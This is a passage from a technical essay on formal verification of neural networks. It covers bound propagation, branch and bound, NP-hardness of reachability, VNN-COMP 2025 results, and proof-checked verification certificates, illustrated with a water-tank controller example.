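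$$x + 10 - 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 \le x + 10 - 0.5(x - 80) = 0.5x + 50 \le 100$$

This statement was easy to find because we chose the weights by hand, with h₁ measuring how far the level is above 80. Training could produce nearly the same controller with fifty hidden units, none of which measures anything an engineer has a name for. *Vehicle* (2022) says that people usually treat networks as black boxes because they can't break them down into components with identifiable sub-tasks. Even someone who knew what a hidden unit did might have trouble using this knowledge, because the standard query language for network verifiers could not express properties of hidden neurons (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, 2025).

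In principle, one can always make an exact statement about a layer by describing the set of all hidden values that can occur. But each ReLU unit can be on or off, so with enough inputs, fifty units can divide this set into as many as 2⁵⁰ pieces, about a quadrillion.

A separate problem, as with learned rewards, is that some networks have no specification even as a whole. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives the example of recognising cats, but adds that people can often state narrower properties that a network should have. Even for the tank, which has a specification, the layers of a trained controller would have none of their own.

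Desmartin and colleagues tried to supply such specifications for a small image classifier. They drew 144 faces, each nine pixels by nine, and labelled them happy or sad. They wanted to prove that the network classifies every face that meets a written definition of a smile as happy, so they specified what each stage of the network should do. Filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image, would detect the lines of a smile. The output of the pooling layer, which condenses the result, would then show two small diagonals in its bottom corners. The final layer would give these positions more weight for "happy" than for "sad".

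When they trained a network to 100 per cent accuracy, it learned different filters, which they found hard to interpret, although its pooling layer still showed a clear pattern. Their claim about the final layer also needed further conditions. Suppose the pooling layer's values are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the weights for "happy" are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and those for "sad" are 0.9, 1, 1 and 1. "Happy" has the larger weight on the one high value, but its total is 10 and the total for "sad" is 12.

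Imandra proved the claim for vectors of any length if the high values are all 1 and the rest are 0. When the condition restricted the weights instead, it could handle only vectors of up to eight entries within five minutes. To use either result, developers would have to build the network to satisfy the corresponding condition, for example by forcing the pooling layer's values to 0 or 1.

Induction works much better on networks whose weights are written to a specification. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write programs that set every weight of a small network without training. They certified 12 of 15 such networks as exact for every input in a stated domain, accounting for rounding in the computer's arithmetic. One of the 12 passed only after a wrong constant was corrected.

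One of these networks finds shortest paths from a source in a graph. It applies the same layer in every round and stores a number for each node, initially 4,096 for the source and 0 for every other node. In each round, a node's number becomes the maximum of its current value and each neighbour's number minus the length of the connecting edge. By induction on the rounds, a node's number after t rounds is 4,096 minus the length of the shortest path with at most t edges, or 0 if this is negative. The proof relies on the weights only to ensure that the layer computes this maximum, which can be verified by checking finitely many cases. With enough rounds, the network is therefore correct on graphs of every size, for distances up to 4,096. On a chain of edges of length 1, it failed at step 4,097, as predicted.

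This network has the same kind of layered structure as a trained one, but its author knew what the numbers should mean after every round. (Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program would be simpler if one only wants the rule.) The second premise of the original objection should therefore be that trained networks usually lack a statement about each layer that is true, short enough to check, and strong enough to imply the claim about the whole network.

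### Sums of trees, and networks with memory

If this repaired objection is right, symbolic components without such statements should be hard to verify too. A tree ensemble is a good test. It adds up the outputs of many decision trees, often trained one after another, each to correct the errors of the trees before it. Each tree is readable and is an inductive datatype.

An ensemble for the tank might consist of two trees, If(x ≤ 50, Act(10), Act(0)) and If(x ≤ 50, Act(0), Act(10)). Their outputs sum to 10 at every level, but adding the largest output of each tree gives a bound of 20. A more accurate method has to track which leaves can occur together. This is easy for one variable, because the thresholds divide the levels into a modest number of intervals.

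With many variables, finding the maximum of a sum of decision trees can be as hard as checking whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Suppose each condition has a form like "A or not B or C", where each letter is true or false. For each condition, a tree with three tests can output 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of m such trees can reach m only if some choice of true and false satisfies all m conditions. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

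The difficulty is therefore not unique to neural networks. The 3-SAT example also shows that it can remain even when every part has a clear purpose, as each tree does. An induction over the list of trees needs a statement about the first k trees together. Unless the trees have some special pattern, an exact statement may have to record an enormous number of combinations.

Proofs about recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, also need induction over time. Suppose the tank's controller stores a smoothed value v of the free space s. At each step it replaces v with (v + s)/2 and then orders 0.1 times the new v. The requirement s ≥ 0 is not an invariant on its own. If v is 100 and s is 5, the new v is 52.5 and the controller orders 5.25, which overflows the tank.

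A stronger invariant, 0 ≤ v ≤ 2s, does work. If it holds, the new v is at most 1.5s, so the order is at most 0.15s and at least 0.85s remains free. Twice this is 1.7s, which is at least the new v, and outflow only adds free space, so the invariant still holds after the step. If the controller starts with v = s, the tank never overflows. We could find this invariant because v has a known meaning. For a trained network with hundreds of hidden values, someone would have to find a relation that links all of them to the tank and that every step preserves.

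Sometimes a computer can find the invariant by listing the states that occur. Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified a written recurrent network that finds genes in DNA. A search showed that its hidden state takes only three values, so checking the transitions among them proved the network correct for sequences of every length. Hidden states in trained networks usually vary almost continuously, which makes such a list impractical.

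A language model that writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time also runs in a loop, because each new token becomes part of the next input. The text so far is a list, so there is a datatype to induct over. Suppose we want to prove that the text never contains a certain password. The inductive step must then hold for every text without the password, including texts the model would never write. A filter that blocks any token that would complete the password makes this step easy to prove, and as with the tank's shield, the proof needs no facts about the model. Without the filter, the prover has to show how the network responds to an unlimited number of possible texts, and would probably need a stronger invariant than the absence of the password.

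### Structure and cost

Some supporters of formal verification hold both that proofs about programs succeed because they exploit inductive structure and that proofs about trained networks are not worth pursuing. The second view need not follow from the first, because it can rest solely on how much computation the proofs require. Even for toy transformers, small versions of the networks behind language models, the computation required for one prominent kind of proof grows almost with the cube of the model's width, so doubling the width requires nearly eight times as much computation.

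A sufficiently efficient way to check particular weights would answer this objection, even if nobody ever found out what the individual layers do. Pointing out that a network is a list of layers isn't enough.

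## How is a property of one trained network proved, and at what cost?

Given a trained network f, a set P of inputs and a set Q of acceptable outputs, a verifier checks whether any input in P produces an output outside Q. This check is called a reachability query. Such an input is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. If there is none, the reachability property holds. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verifiers mostly work with sets defined by linear inequalities, such as a range for each input.

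We start with the one-unit tank controller f(x) = ReLU(10 − 0.1x). We want to prove that for every input level x from 0 to 100, the next level, x + f(x), is at most 100 even if nobody draws water. This requirement involves both the input and the output, which the standard query format doesn't allow. The usual solution is to add a connection that carries x past the ReLU, so that the network itself outputs x + f(x). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that does this for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft.

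### Interval bounds

The fastest form of bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for every number in the network, one layer at a time. In the tank, x lies between 0 and 100, so 10 − 0.1x lies between 0 and 10, and so does its ReLU. Adding x gives an upper bound of 110 on the next level. The controller is safe, but this bound is too loose to prove it, because it combines the highest level with the largest order, and the controller orders 10 only when the tank is empty.

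One remedy is to split the range of levels and bound each piece separately. For levels between c and d, the next level is at most d + 10 − 0.1c. This gives 60 for the lower half, from 0 to 50, which is within the limit of 100. The upper half gives 105, so we split it again. The piece from 50 to 75 passes with 80, but the piece from 75 to 100 fails with 102.5. However often we split, the top piece [c, 100] has a bound of 110 − 0.1c, which is above 100 for every c below 100. Each halving of the top piece halves the excess but never removes it. If the tank could hold 101 units, four halvings would be enough. Splitting with interval bounds therefore works when a property holds with some margin, but it can run forever when there is none.

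### Linear bounds

Linear bounds avoid this problem by expressing each value in terms of the input. At levels from 0 to 100, 10 − 0.1x is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. The next level is exactly x + 10 − 0.1x = 0.9x + 10, which is at most 100. This proves the property without any splitting.

When the input z of a ReLU can be either negative or positive, the ReLU is no longer a single straight line. If z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, two straight lines still enclose it:

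$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l} \qquad \text{for any } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

To bound the output from above, the verifier works backwards from the output formula, replacing each hidden value with its upper line if its coefficient is positive and its lower line if it is negative. This leaves a linear formula in the input x, whose maximum over a range is easy to calculate. Researchers developed this method under two names, CROWN and DeepPoly, as LeCates and Wu (2026) explain in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*.

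The choice of α can decide whether a proof succeeds. Take the two-unit controller from the first section, 10 − 0.5 ReLU(x − 80) + 0.5 ReLU(x − 100). Up to level 100 the second ReLU is always 0, while the input of the first lies between −80 and 20. Replacing the first ReLU by α(x − 80) shows that the next level is at most

$$x + 10 - 0.5\,\alpha\,(x - 80)$$

which is largest at x = 100, where it equals 110 − 10α. With α = 0 the bound is 110, and the proof fails. With α = 1 it is 100, and the proof succeeds. A common rule of thumb sets α to 0 when the range of z extends further below zero than above, as it does here. A method called α-CROWN instead adjusts α by gradient descent until the bound stops improving, so it would move α to 1. LeCates and Wu report that α-CROWN underlies the two best tools in the last two verification competitions.

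With α = 1, the lower line means that ReLU(x − 80) is at least x − 80, which is the statement about the hidden layer that we had to find by hand in the previous section. Bound propagation produces such statements automatically for every layer of a trained network, even if nobody knows what the hidden units mean. The statements are always true (apart from rounding errors) and short enough to check, but they may be too weak to prove the claim.

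### Splitting on the sign of a ReLU

Suppose a faulty sensor can report levels up to 120, and we want to prove that the two-unit controller still never orders more than 10. Interval bounds prove only that it never orders more than 20. Both ReLUs can now receive negative or positive inputs, so even with the best α, linear bounds only reduce this limit to about 16.7.

The verifier can then check two cases. If the reading is at most 100, the second ReLU is 0 and the order is at most 10. If the reading is above 100, both ReLUs are on, and the order is 10 − 0.5(x − 80) + 0.5(x − 100) = 0. Together these cases prove the claim.

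This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes bounds, splits the problem if they are inconclusive, discards every case that passes, and continues with the others. Splitting on signs always ends, because the network is linear once the sign of every ReLU's input is fixed. A linear program, which maximizes a linear formula under linear constraints, then decides exactly whether the property holds in that case.

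However, each ReLU whose input has an undetermined sign can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Some combinations are impossible. For example, the two-unit controller has three cases instead of four because a reading can't be both below 80 and above 100. Better bounds also reduce the number of cases to check separately, by fixing some signs before any splitting and settling many cases at once afterwards.

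If a network has only a few inputs, splitting their ranges may take less computation than splitting ReLUs. Halving each of five ranges gives 32 boxes, but a small colour image has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, one of the tools in the competition, therefore splits inputs for small problems and ReLUs for larger networks.

A verifier can also hand the whole search to a general solver. For an SMT solver, the formula for each ReLU with input z and output h says that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z < 0 and h = 0. For mixed-integer programming, which allows some variables in a linear program to take only whole-number values, a switch d replaces the "or":

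$$z = h - s, \qquad 0 \le h \le M(1 - d), \qquad 0 \le s \le M d, \qquad d \in \{0, 1\}$$

If d = 0, then s must be 0, so h = z and the ReLU is on. If d = 1, then h must be 0 and the ReLU is off. The constant M must be at least as large as the absolute value of any z the unit can take, so this encoding first needs bounds on z for every unit. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with branch and bound for most networks and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller ones.

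### Why some queries are hard

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Reluplex, Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued that the reachability problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that any counterexample has a short description that a computer can check quickly, and that a fast method for finding counterexamples would also give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions can be checked this way. Sälzer and Lange found gaps in both parts of the proof and filled them in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), and gave a fuller version in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

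For the first part, Katz and colleagues proposed to guess a counterexample and run the network on it, but they did not show that whenever a counterexample exists, one can be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are on. With that pattern fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a counterexample that matches the guess, if there is one, in polynomial time. Networks with a bounded number of ReLUs can therefore be checked in polynomial time by trying every combination.

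The second part translates 3-SAT, the previous section's problem of satisfying a list of conditions such as "A or not B or C", into a network. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each of the n letters and computes

$$\sum_{i} \bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - \tfrac12)\bigr) \;-\; \sum_{j} \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t_j)$$

Here t_j is a sum of three terms, one for each part of condition j. A letter X contributes x, and its negation contributes 1 − x. For "A or not B or C", t_j is a + (1 − b) + c.

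Each term of the first sum is the distance between x_i and ½, which is at most ½ and equals ½ only if x_i is 0 or 1. The second sum subtracts nothing if every t_j is at least 1. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, t_j is the number of true parts in condition j. The output therefore reaches n/2 exactly when the inputs represent a choice of true and false that satisfies every condition. A fast way to decide whether the output can reach n/2 would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

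In the original proof, a different component was supposed to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. It computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε, and the specification requires the result to lie between 0 and ε. But for x = ½ the result is 0, so an input halfway between true and false meets the specification. Katz and colleagues later repaired this part themselves.

The network in the corrected proof has a single hidden layer and one output, so the problem is NP-hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange also show that it stays NP-hard if all weights and biases come from just three values: a negative number, zero and a positive number.

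NP-hardness means that no algorithm answers every query quickly unless P = NP, but queries about a particular trained network may still be easy. For one of the competition's benchmarks, the designer turned 100 random 3-SAT problems, each with up to 100 letters, into one-layer ReLU networks much like the one above. Three of the seven tools answered all 100 correctly.

A single input is enough to disprove a false property, but proving a true one may require covering an enormous number of cases. Most complexity theorists believe that some true properties have no short proof.

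### Networks that read sequences

The networks discussed so far have a fixed number of inputs. Recurrent networks and transformers can process sequences of any length, and for some idealised versions no algorithm can answer every verification query.

In the 1990s, Siegelmann and Sontag proved that a recurrent network can simulate any Turing machine if it has rational weights, exact arithmetic and an activation that clips values to the range from 0 to 1. With exact arithmetic, the digits of a single hidden value can serve as unlimited memory. The problem of determining whether such a network ever produces a given output is therefore undecidable, meaning no algorithm gives the right answer in every case.

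The result depends on unlimited running time and unlimited precision. If the query covers only a fixed number of steps, we can write them as the layers of an ordinary ReLU network, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) clips z to the range from 0 to 1. If every hidden value has a fixed number of bits, the network has finitely many states, and a search can settle the question in principle. But 100 hidden values of 16 bits each have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible states.

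*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) asks whether a given transformer encoder, used here to accept or reject sequences, accepts any sequence at all. The paper's results depend on what the encoder and the query allow:

- For a certain class of encoders, and for every class that includes it, the problem is undecidable when sequences can have any length. It remains undecidable for this class even if the encoder may use only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the sequence's length.
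- If the query sets a maximum length, the problem is decidable for all computable encoders.
- With fixed-width arithmetic and an encoding of positions that repeats periodically, the problem is decidable without a limit on length. The paper places it in NEXPTIME, a class that allows exponential time even for a machine that can guess.

Deployed transformers use fixed-width numbers and usually have a maximum input length, so the undecidability results don't apply to them directly. But a decidable query may still be infeasible to answer, since even a short text has too many possible versions to check one by one.

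### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

The oldest benchmark for neural network verifiers is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Each network's five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

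Unlike most trained networks, these came with requirements that engineers could write down. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network must never output "clear of conflict". The query for this requirement specifies a range for each of the five inputs and a condition on the order of the output values.

Reluplex, the first tool to check these properties, extends the simplex algorithm for linear programs. It starts by ignoring the connection between each ReLU's input and output, then repairs violated connections one at a time, and splits the problem into cases only if the repairs keep failing. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

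In the 2025 competition, the tools had 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property. Three of them, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, settled all 186. The first query on the list took nnenum 1.4 seconds. Some of the improvement since 2017 comes from faster computers, but much of it must come from better algorithms, because an exhaustive search through the sign patterns would take too long on any hardware. The check is now routine enough that MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* presents it as an example for users of a commercial toolbox.

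The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so the network violates the required property in a quarter of the cases. The 139 proofs cover only single advisories. Proving that the aircraft stay apart during a whole encounter requires analyzing the closed loop.

### What the tools can settle now

The 2025 competition appears to be the latest with a full published report. The organisers planned to present results for the next one in Lisbon in July 2026, according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*. In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 main benchmarks and nine additional ones, with at most six hours of computing time per benchmark. α,β-CROWN won, settling 2,575 of about 2,700 queries on the main benchmarks, or 95 per cent. These are its results on five benchmarks, where a query counts as solved if the tool either proved the property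 or found a counterexample:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| TinyImageNet images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 175 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 129 of 200 |
| CIFAR-10 images, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 125 of 200 |

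The sentence benchmark accounts for two fifths of all queries and uses the smallest of these networks, so the overall figure of 95 per cent overstates how advanced the field is.

The results for images are harder to interpret. The α,β-CROWN team proposed all three image benchmarks and left out queries that simple linear bounds could already settle, so the tools may settle a larger share of ordinary images. But the CIFAR-100 networks and the transformers were trained in ways that make them more robust or easier to verify, and networks from ordinary training would probably do worse.

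A network's size alone doesn't determine how much computation a proof takes. VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, was the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries about it. Some of these queries allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most ReLUs with a fixed sign. The tool also settled all 21 queries about image generators, some of them vision transformers, with up to 68 million parameters. Only five inputs could vary in those queries.

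The cost also depends on how a network computes its function. The one-unit tank controller has no ReLU of undetermined sign at levels from 0 to 100. But for z = 10 − 0.1x we could replace ReLU(z) by

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(5 - z) + 5$$

which always has the same value at these levels and contains two ReLUs of undetermined sign. A benchmark called Relusplitter rewrites networks in a similar way without changing their outputs. α,β-CROWN settled 78 per cent of its queries, and the runner-up on that benchmark, PyRAT, settled 35 per cent, although the rewritten networks came with three times the usual time limit.

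Some of the answers were wrong. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so if two tools give different answers, they accept that a property is false only if the tool reporting this supplies a working counterexample. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the error can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Allowing for small rounding errors, the organisers counted 437 wrong answers from SobolBox, which samples inputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. They counted between 2 and 20 each from CORA, NNV, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, and none from α,β-CROWN or nnenum. NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 properties as proved, but 19 of these results were wrong. This may be because one of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees.

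### Transformers

The vision transformers in the table have only two or three layers with three attention heads each. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to analyse. The two models classify only about 60 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the tools had to prove that the answer stays the same if every colour value changes by at most 1 on a scale of 255. Even so, the best tool settled only 125 of the 200 queries, while PyRAT settled 83 and NeuralSAT 67.

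Transformers are hard to verify partly because attention is not piecewise linear. It multiplies values that both depend on the input, and it uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. Fixing the sign of every ReLU's input therefore doesn't make a transformer linear. A verifier has to bound each of these operations above and below with simpler functions, and split their ranges to tighten the bounds. α,β-CROWN supports this, but newer tools don't always. The operations supported by Luna, LeCates and Wu's faster implementation of α-CROWN, include convolutions, ReLU and a few others, but not yet the exponential step of attention.

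The sentence benchmark also involves a transformer, but the proofs don't cover it. This transformer is a language model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A small network then uses the list to classify the sentence, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a machine. The designers generated variants of each sentence, with typing errors or different wording, and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting lists. The tools prove that the small network gives the same answer everywhere in this box. Another paraphrase is covered only if the language model places it inside the box.

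### Why most proofs are about robustness

Most of these image queries ask about local robustness. A network f is robust around an input x̂ if small changes to the input cause only small changes in the output:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \|f(x) - f(\hat{x})\| \le \delta$$

For a classifier, the usual requirement is that the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Interest in this property grew after Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to see can make an accurate classifier give a wrong answer.

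Robustness is popular partly because it needs little specification. Anyone with a set of labelled images can choose an ε and require the label to stay the same around each one. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover all the inputs the network will receive in use. This set usually has no precise definition, so people approximate it with small regions around known examples. Robustness also suits the tools, because a small region fixes the signs of many ReLU inputs and the query involves only one run of one network. A claim that any two similar inputs, anywhere in the input space, get similar outputs compares two runs, and the standard query format can't express it without special tooling.

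Verifiers also prove other properties when someone can state them. In the competition, these included limits on voltage and power flow in an electricity grid, and a requirement that a database component never give a smaller estimate for a larger input. For a network that predicts how long an aircraft part will last, some properties required the prediction to lie in a given range whenever the sensor readings were in specified ranges. In most of these examples, as in ACAS Xu, the inputs are physical quantities or counts with a known meaning.

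A robustness proof doesn't show that the network's answer is right. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the proof shows that it makes the same mistake for every nearby image. The two tank controllers from the previous section, ReLU(10 − 0.1x) and ReLU(10 − 0.09x), are both robust around every level, because a change of 1 unit in the level never changes the order by more than 0.1. But only the first is safe, even though the second is less sensitive to the level.

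The regions are also often very small. One benchmark tests whether a robot's camera still recognises an object after a slight movement, a more realistic change than altering pixels independently. The tools settled nearly all of its queries, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

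## Can a proof assistant check a result about a trained network?

Anyone can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network, but there is no such simple check when the verifier reports that a property holds. A mature verifier is a large program full of optimisations, and *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) calls proving it correct close to infeasible. The paper instead uses an approach that developers of SMT solvers had already tried. The verifier can use any method to find a proof, but it also writes a certificate that a much smaller program can check, so only the smaller program has to be correct.

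### Adding up inequalities

The one-unit tank controller leads from level x to level 0.9x + 10 if nobody draws water. Suppose a verifier claims that the next level never reaches 101. A counterexample would have to satisfy two inequalities:

$$100 - x \ge 0 \qquad\qquad 0.9x + 10 - 101 \ge 0$$

We multiply the first inequality by 0.9 and add the second. The x cancels, leaving −1 ≥ 0, which is false, so no level satisfies both inequalities. The certificate consists of the two multipliers, 0.9 and 1. If we replace 101 with any other level c, the same multipliers give 100 − c ≥ 0. This is false for every c above 100, so the same multipliers rule out every overflow.

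In general, by Farkas' lemma, a finite system of such inequalities has no solution exactly when there are non-negative multipliers for which the weighted sum of the left-hand sides is a negative constant. (If the system also contains equations, their multipliers can have either sign.) A checker relies only on the direction that is easy to prove, which is that such multipliers rule out a solution. At a solution, every left-hand side would be at least 0, so the weighted sum could not be negative. The other direction, which is harder to prove, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever there is no solution. A verifier based on the simplex algorithm can read them off from its own calculation.

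### A tree of cases

Farkas' lemma covers only linear conditions. A ReLU with input z and output h always satisfies the linear conditions h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and splitting on the sign of z, as in branch and bound, makes the ReLU linear in each case.

For the two-unit controller with sensor readings up to 120, we had to split to prove that it never orders more than 10. Let h₁ = ReLU(x − 80) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 100). An order of 11 or more would require

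$$10 - 0.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 - 11 \ge 0$$

The certificate splits on the second ReLU.

In the *off* case, h₂ = 0. We add half of h₁ ≥ 0 to the inequality above and subtract half of the equation h₂ = 0. The total is −1.

In the *on* case, h₂ = x − 100. We add half of h₁ − (x − 80) ≥ 0 and half of the equation (x − 100) − h₂ = 0. The variables cancel again, leaving −1 + 40 − 50 = −11.

Both totals are negative, so no reading leads to an order of 11. The first ReLU never needs a split. For a larger network the cases can nest to any depth, so certificates form an inductive datatype with two constructors. Leaf(m) holds a list of multipliers, and Split(i, p, q) holds one certificate for the case where ReLU i is off and one for the case where it is on. In simplified form, the checker is

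```
check(Leaf(m), C)         = the sum of the conditions in C, weighted by m,
                            is a negative constant
check(Split(i, p, q), C)  = check(p, C plus "ReLU i is off")
                            and check(q, C plus "ReLU i is on")
```

where C is the current list of linear conditions, and the checker also confirms that the multipliers of inequalities are not negative. The theorem is that if check(t, C) succeeds, no values satisfy C together with all the ReLU equations. The proof is by structural induction on t, for every C at once.

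*Case Leaf(m).* This is the easy direction of Farkas' lemma.

*Case Split(i, p, q).* ReLU i is either off or on, so any values that satisfy C and the ReLU equations also satisfy one of the two extended lists. Neither list has a solution by the induction hypotheses, so no such values exist.

This works like the checker for tank programs, except that the induction follows the certificate instead of the controller, so it doesn't matter that nobody can say what a trained network's layers are for. The verifier has to find the intermediate statements, and the theorem covers any tree it finds for any ReLU network. But the tree can be enormous, because it records every case the verifier had to check separately.

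### A proved checker for Marabou

Marabou is a verifier that, like Reluplex, combines the simplex algorithm with case splits. In 2022, Isac and others extended it to produce certificates of this kind, but their checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers and had not been proved correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new checker in Imandra, which can both run a program and prove theorems about it, and proved the soundness theorem above for the real format.

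In that format, a leaf stores multipliers only for the network's equations, and the checker works out the multipliers for the bounds on each variable. A split can also divide the range of one variable at a chosen value. The checker uses exact arithmetic and confirms that every ReLU named in a split occurs in the original query. Imandra found the induction scheme by itself, but people had to supply lemmas, such as one stating that the two cases of a split cover every possibility. The proof of the Farkas direction, with its lemmas, takes nearly 200 lines.

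Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries that Marabou could prove quickly. One network predicts collisions between two vehicles and has 137 ReLUs, and the robot controllers in the other set have 32. Both are smaller than an ACAS Xu network, which has 300. Marabou produced 506 certificates, and they checked the 456 that were smaller than 5 megabytes. The checker accepted all of them. These are the average times per query, in seconds:

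| | Collision prediction | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou finds the proof | 5.40 | 5.62 |
| C++ checker | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Proved checker in Imandra | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Checking a proof normally takes less work than finding it, and the C++ times show the same is true here. The proved checker, however, took more than four times as long as the search, which Desmartin and colleagues attribute mainly to exact arithmetic and to storing vectors as lists. A better implementation could probably remove much of the difference.

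A harder limit comes from the shortcuts Marabou uses to speed up its search. They use facts about each ReLU to tighten the bounds on other variables, and they don't follow from Farkas' lemma. Desmartin and colleagues implemented a check for these steps but have not proved it sound, so they turned these proof steps off for their experiments. They describe the shortcuts as key to handling larger queries. Marabou also produces no certificates for curved functions such as the exponential in attention, which it can only approximate.

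The theorem starts from a list of equations, bounds and ReLUs. If the software that wrote this list copied the network incorrectly, the checker can accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

### One definition for running and proving

Developers typically train a network in PyTorch, export it to a standard file format, and pass the file to a verifier, which interprets it with its own code. Any of these steps can introduce this kind of mistake by changing a detail, such as how a layer treats the edge of an image. *TorchLean* tries to prevent this by defining the network once, in Lean, as a graph of operations. Programs that run the network, compute its gradients or bound its outputs all refer to this graph. People can import existing networks, but the script that converts them is trusted rather than proved correct.

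TorchLean contains a full soundness proof for interval bounds, by induction over the nodes of the graph in the order of computation. For the tighter linear bounds, it proves the rules for selected operations, including the upper and lower lines for ReLU.

An optimiser outside Lean, such as α-CROWN, searches for good lines by choosing the slope α of each lower line. Lean only has to confirm that α is between 0 and 1 and recompute the bound, so a poor choice of α can make the proof fail but can't make a false claim pass. TorchLean handles splits similarly. An outside tool proposes the regions, and the checker confirms that they cover the whole input range and that the property holds in each.

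Lean's own bounds are still much weaker than those of the specialised tools. On 30 queries about classifiers of handwritten digits, interval bounds in Lean proved none and linear bounds proved 6. Importing optimised slopes reduced the time from 22.6 to 14.2 seconds but proved no further queries. α-CROWN, running outside Lean, proved 13 in about 8 seconds, but these don't count as Lean results until Lean has replayed the bounds used to prove them.

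Even the 6 are less certain than a theorem. To save time, the checker used Lean's built-in 64-bit floating-point numbers, and Lean's kernel has no rules for how these behave. A Lean program computed the bounds and compared them with the property, but the kernel did not check a proof of the result.

### Small networks in Isabelle

A user can also define a trained network inside the proof assistant and prove theorems about it without a verifier or a certificate. *Formalizing Neural Networks* (Brucker and Stell, 2026) provides an Isabelle library for this. The library reads a network trained in TensorFlow, turns every weight into an exact fraction, and generates the network's Isabelle definitions. It describes networks as graphs of neurons and as lists of layers, with proofs that connect the two descriptions. The list version suits calculations with a particular network, and a version with matrices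 suits general theorems.

The example networks are tiny. One reads a 3 × 3 image and picks one of four compass directions. It has three hidden units and a total of 46 weights and offsets. Another has 16 hidden units and decides whether a 2 × 2 image shows a horizontal line, a vertical line or neither. Instead of ReLU, its hidden units output 1 if their input is positive and 0 otherwise.

For the line classifier, Isabelle proves that the whole network equals a short formula. The formula first combines the four pixels, where 0 is white and 1 is black, into

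$$n = x_3 + 2x_2 + 4x_1 + 8x_0$$

For pure black and white pixels, n is the image read as a binary number. The network outputs a line in one direction if n is within about ½ of 3 or 12, a line in the other direction if n is within about ½ of 5 or 10, and no line otherwise. It therefore always assigns exactly one class. Brucker and Stell also prove that the network still recognises each of the four possible lines if black pixels become lighter and white pixels darker by up to 0.04.

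The tolerance is so small because the formula weights the pixels unequally. The pixel x₀ counts eight times as much as x₃, so modest changes in the heavily weighted pixels can move n by more than ½. Brucker and Stell show an image that the network classifies as a horizontal line, although a person would probably not see one. Few networks will reduce to a formula this short, and a classifier with thousands of hidden units would need the automated methods above.

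### Real numbers and the numbers a computer uses

The theorems about the Marabou checker and the Isabelle networks concern exact real numbers. Deployed networks mostly run on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after each operation. Brucker and Stell compared their exact networks with TensorFlow's 32-bit results on sample inputs and found that they agreed to within 0.001, but this test does not establish how closely they agree on other inputs.

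Rounding can matter a great deal. A 32-bit number has 24 binary digits of precision, so it can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217, which rounds down to 16,777,216. Let B be 16,777,216, and suppose we add to the one-unit tank controller a term 10d with

$$d = \mathrm{ReLU}(-B - 1 + B + 1)$$

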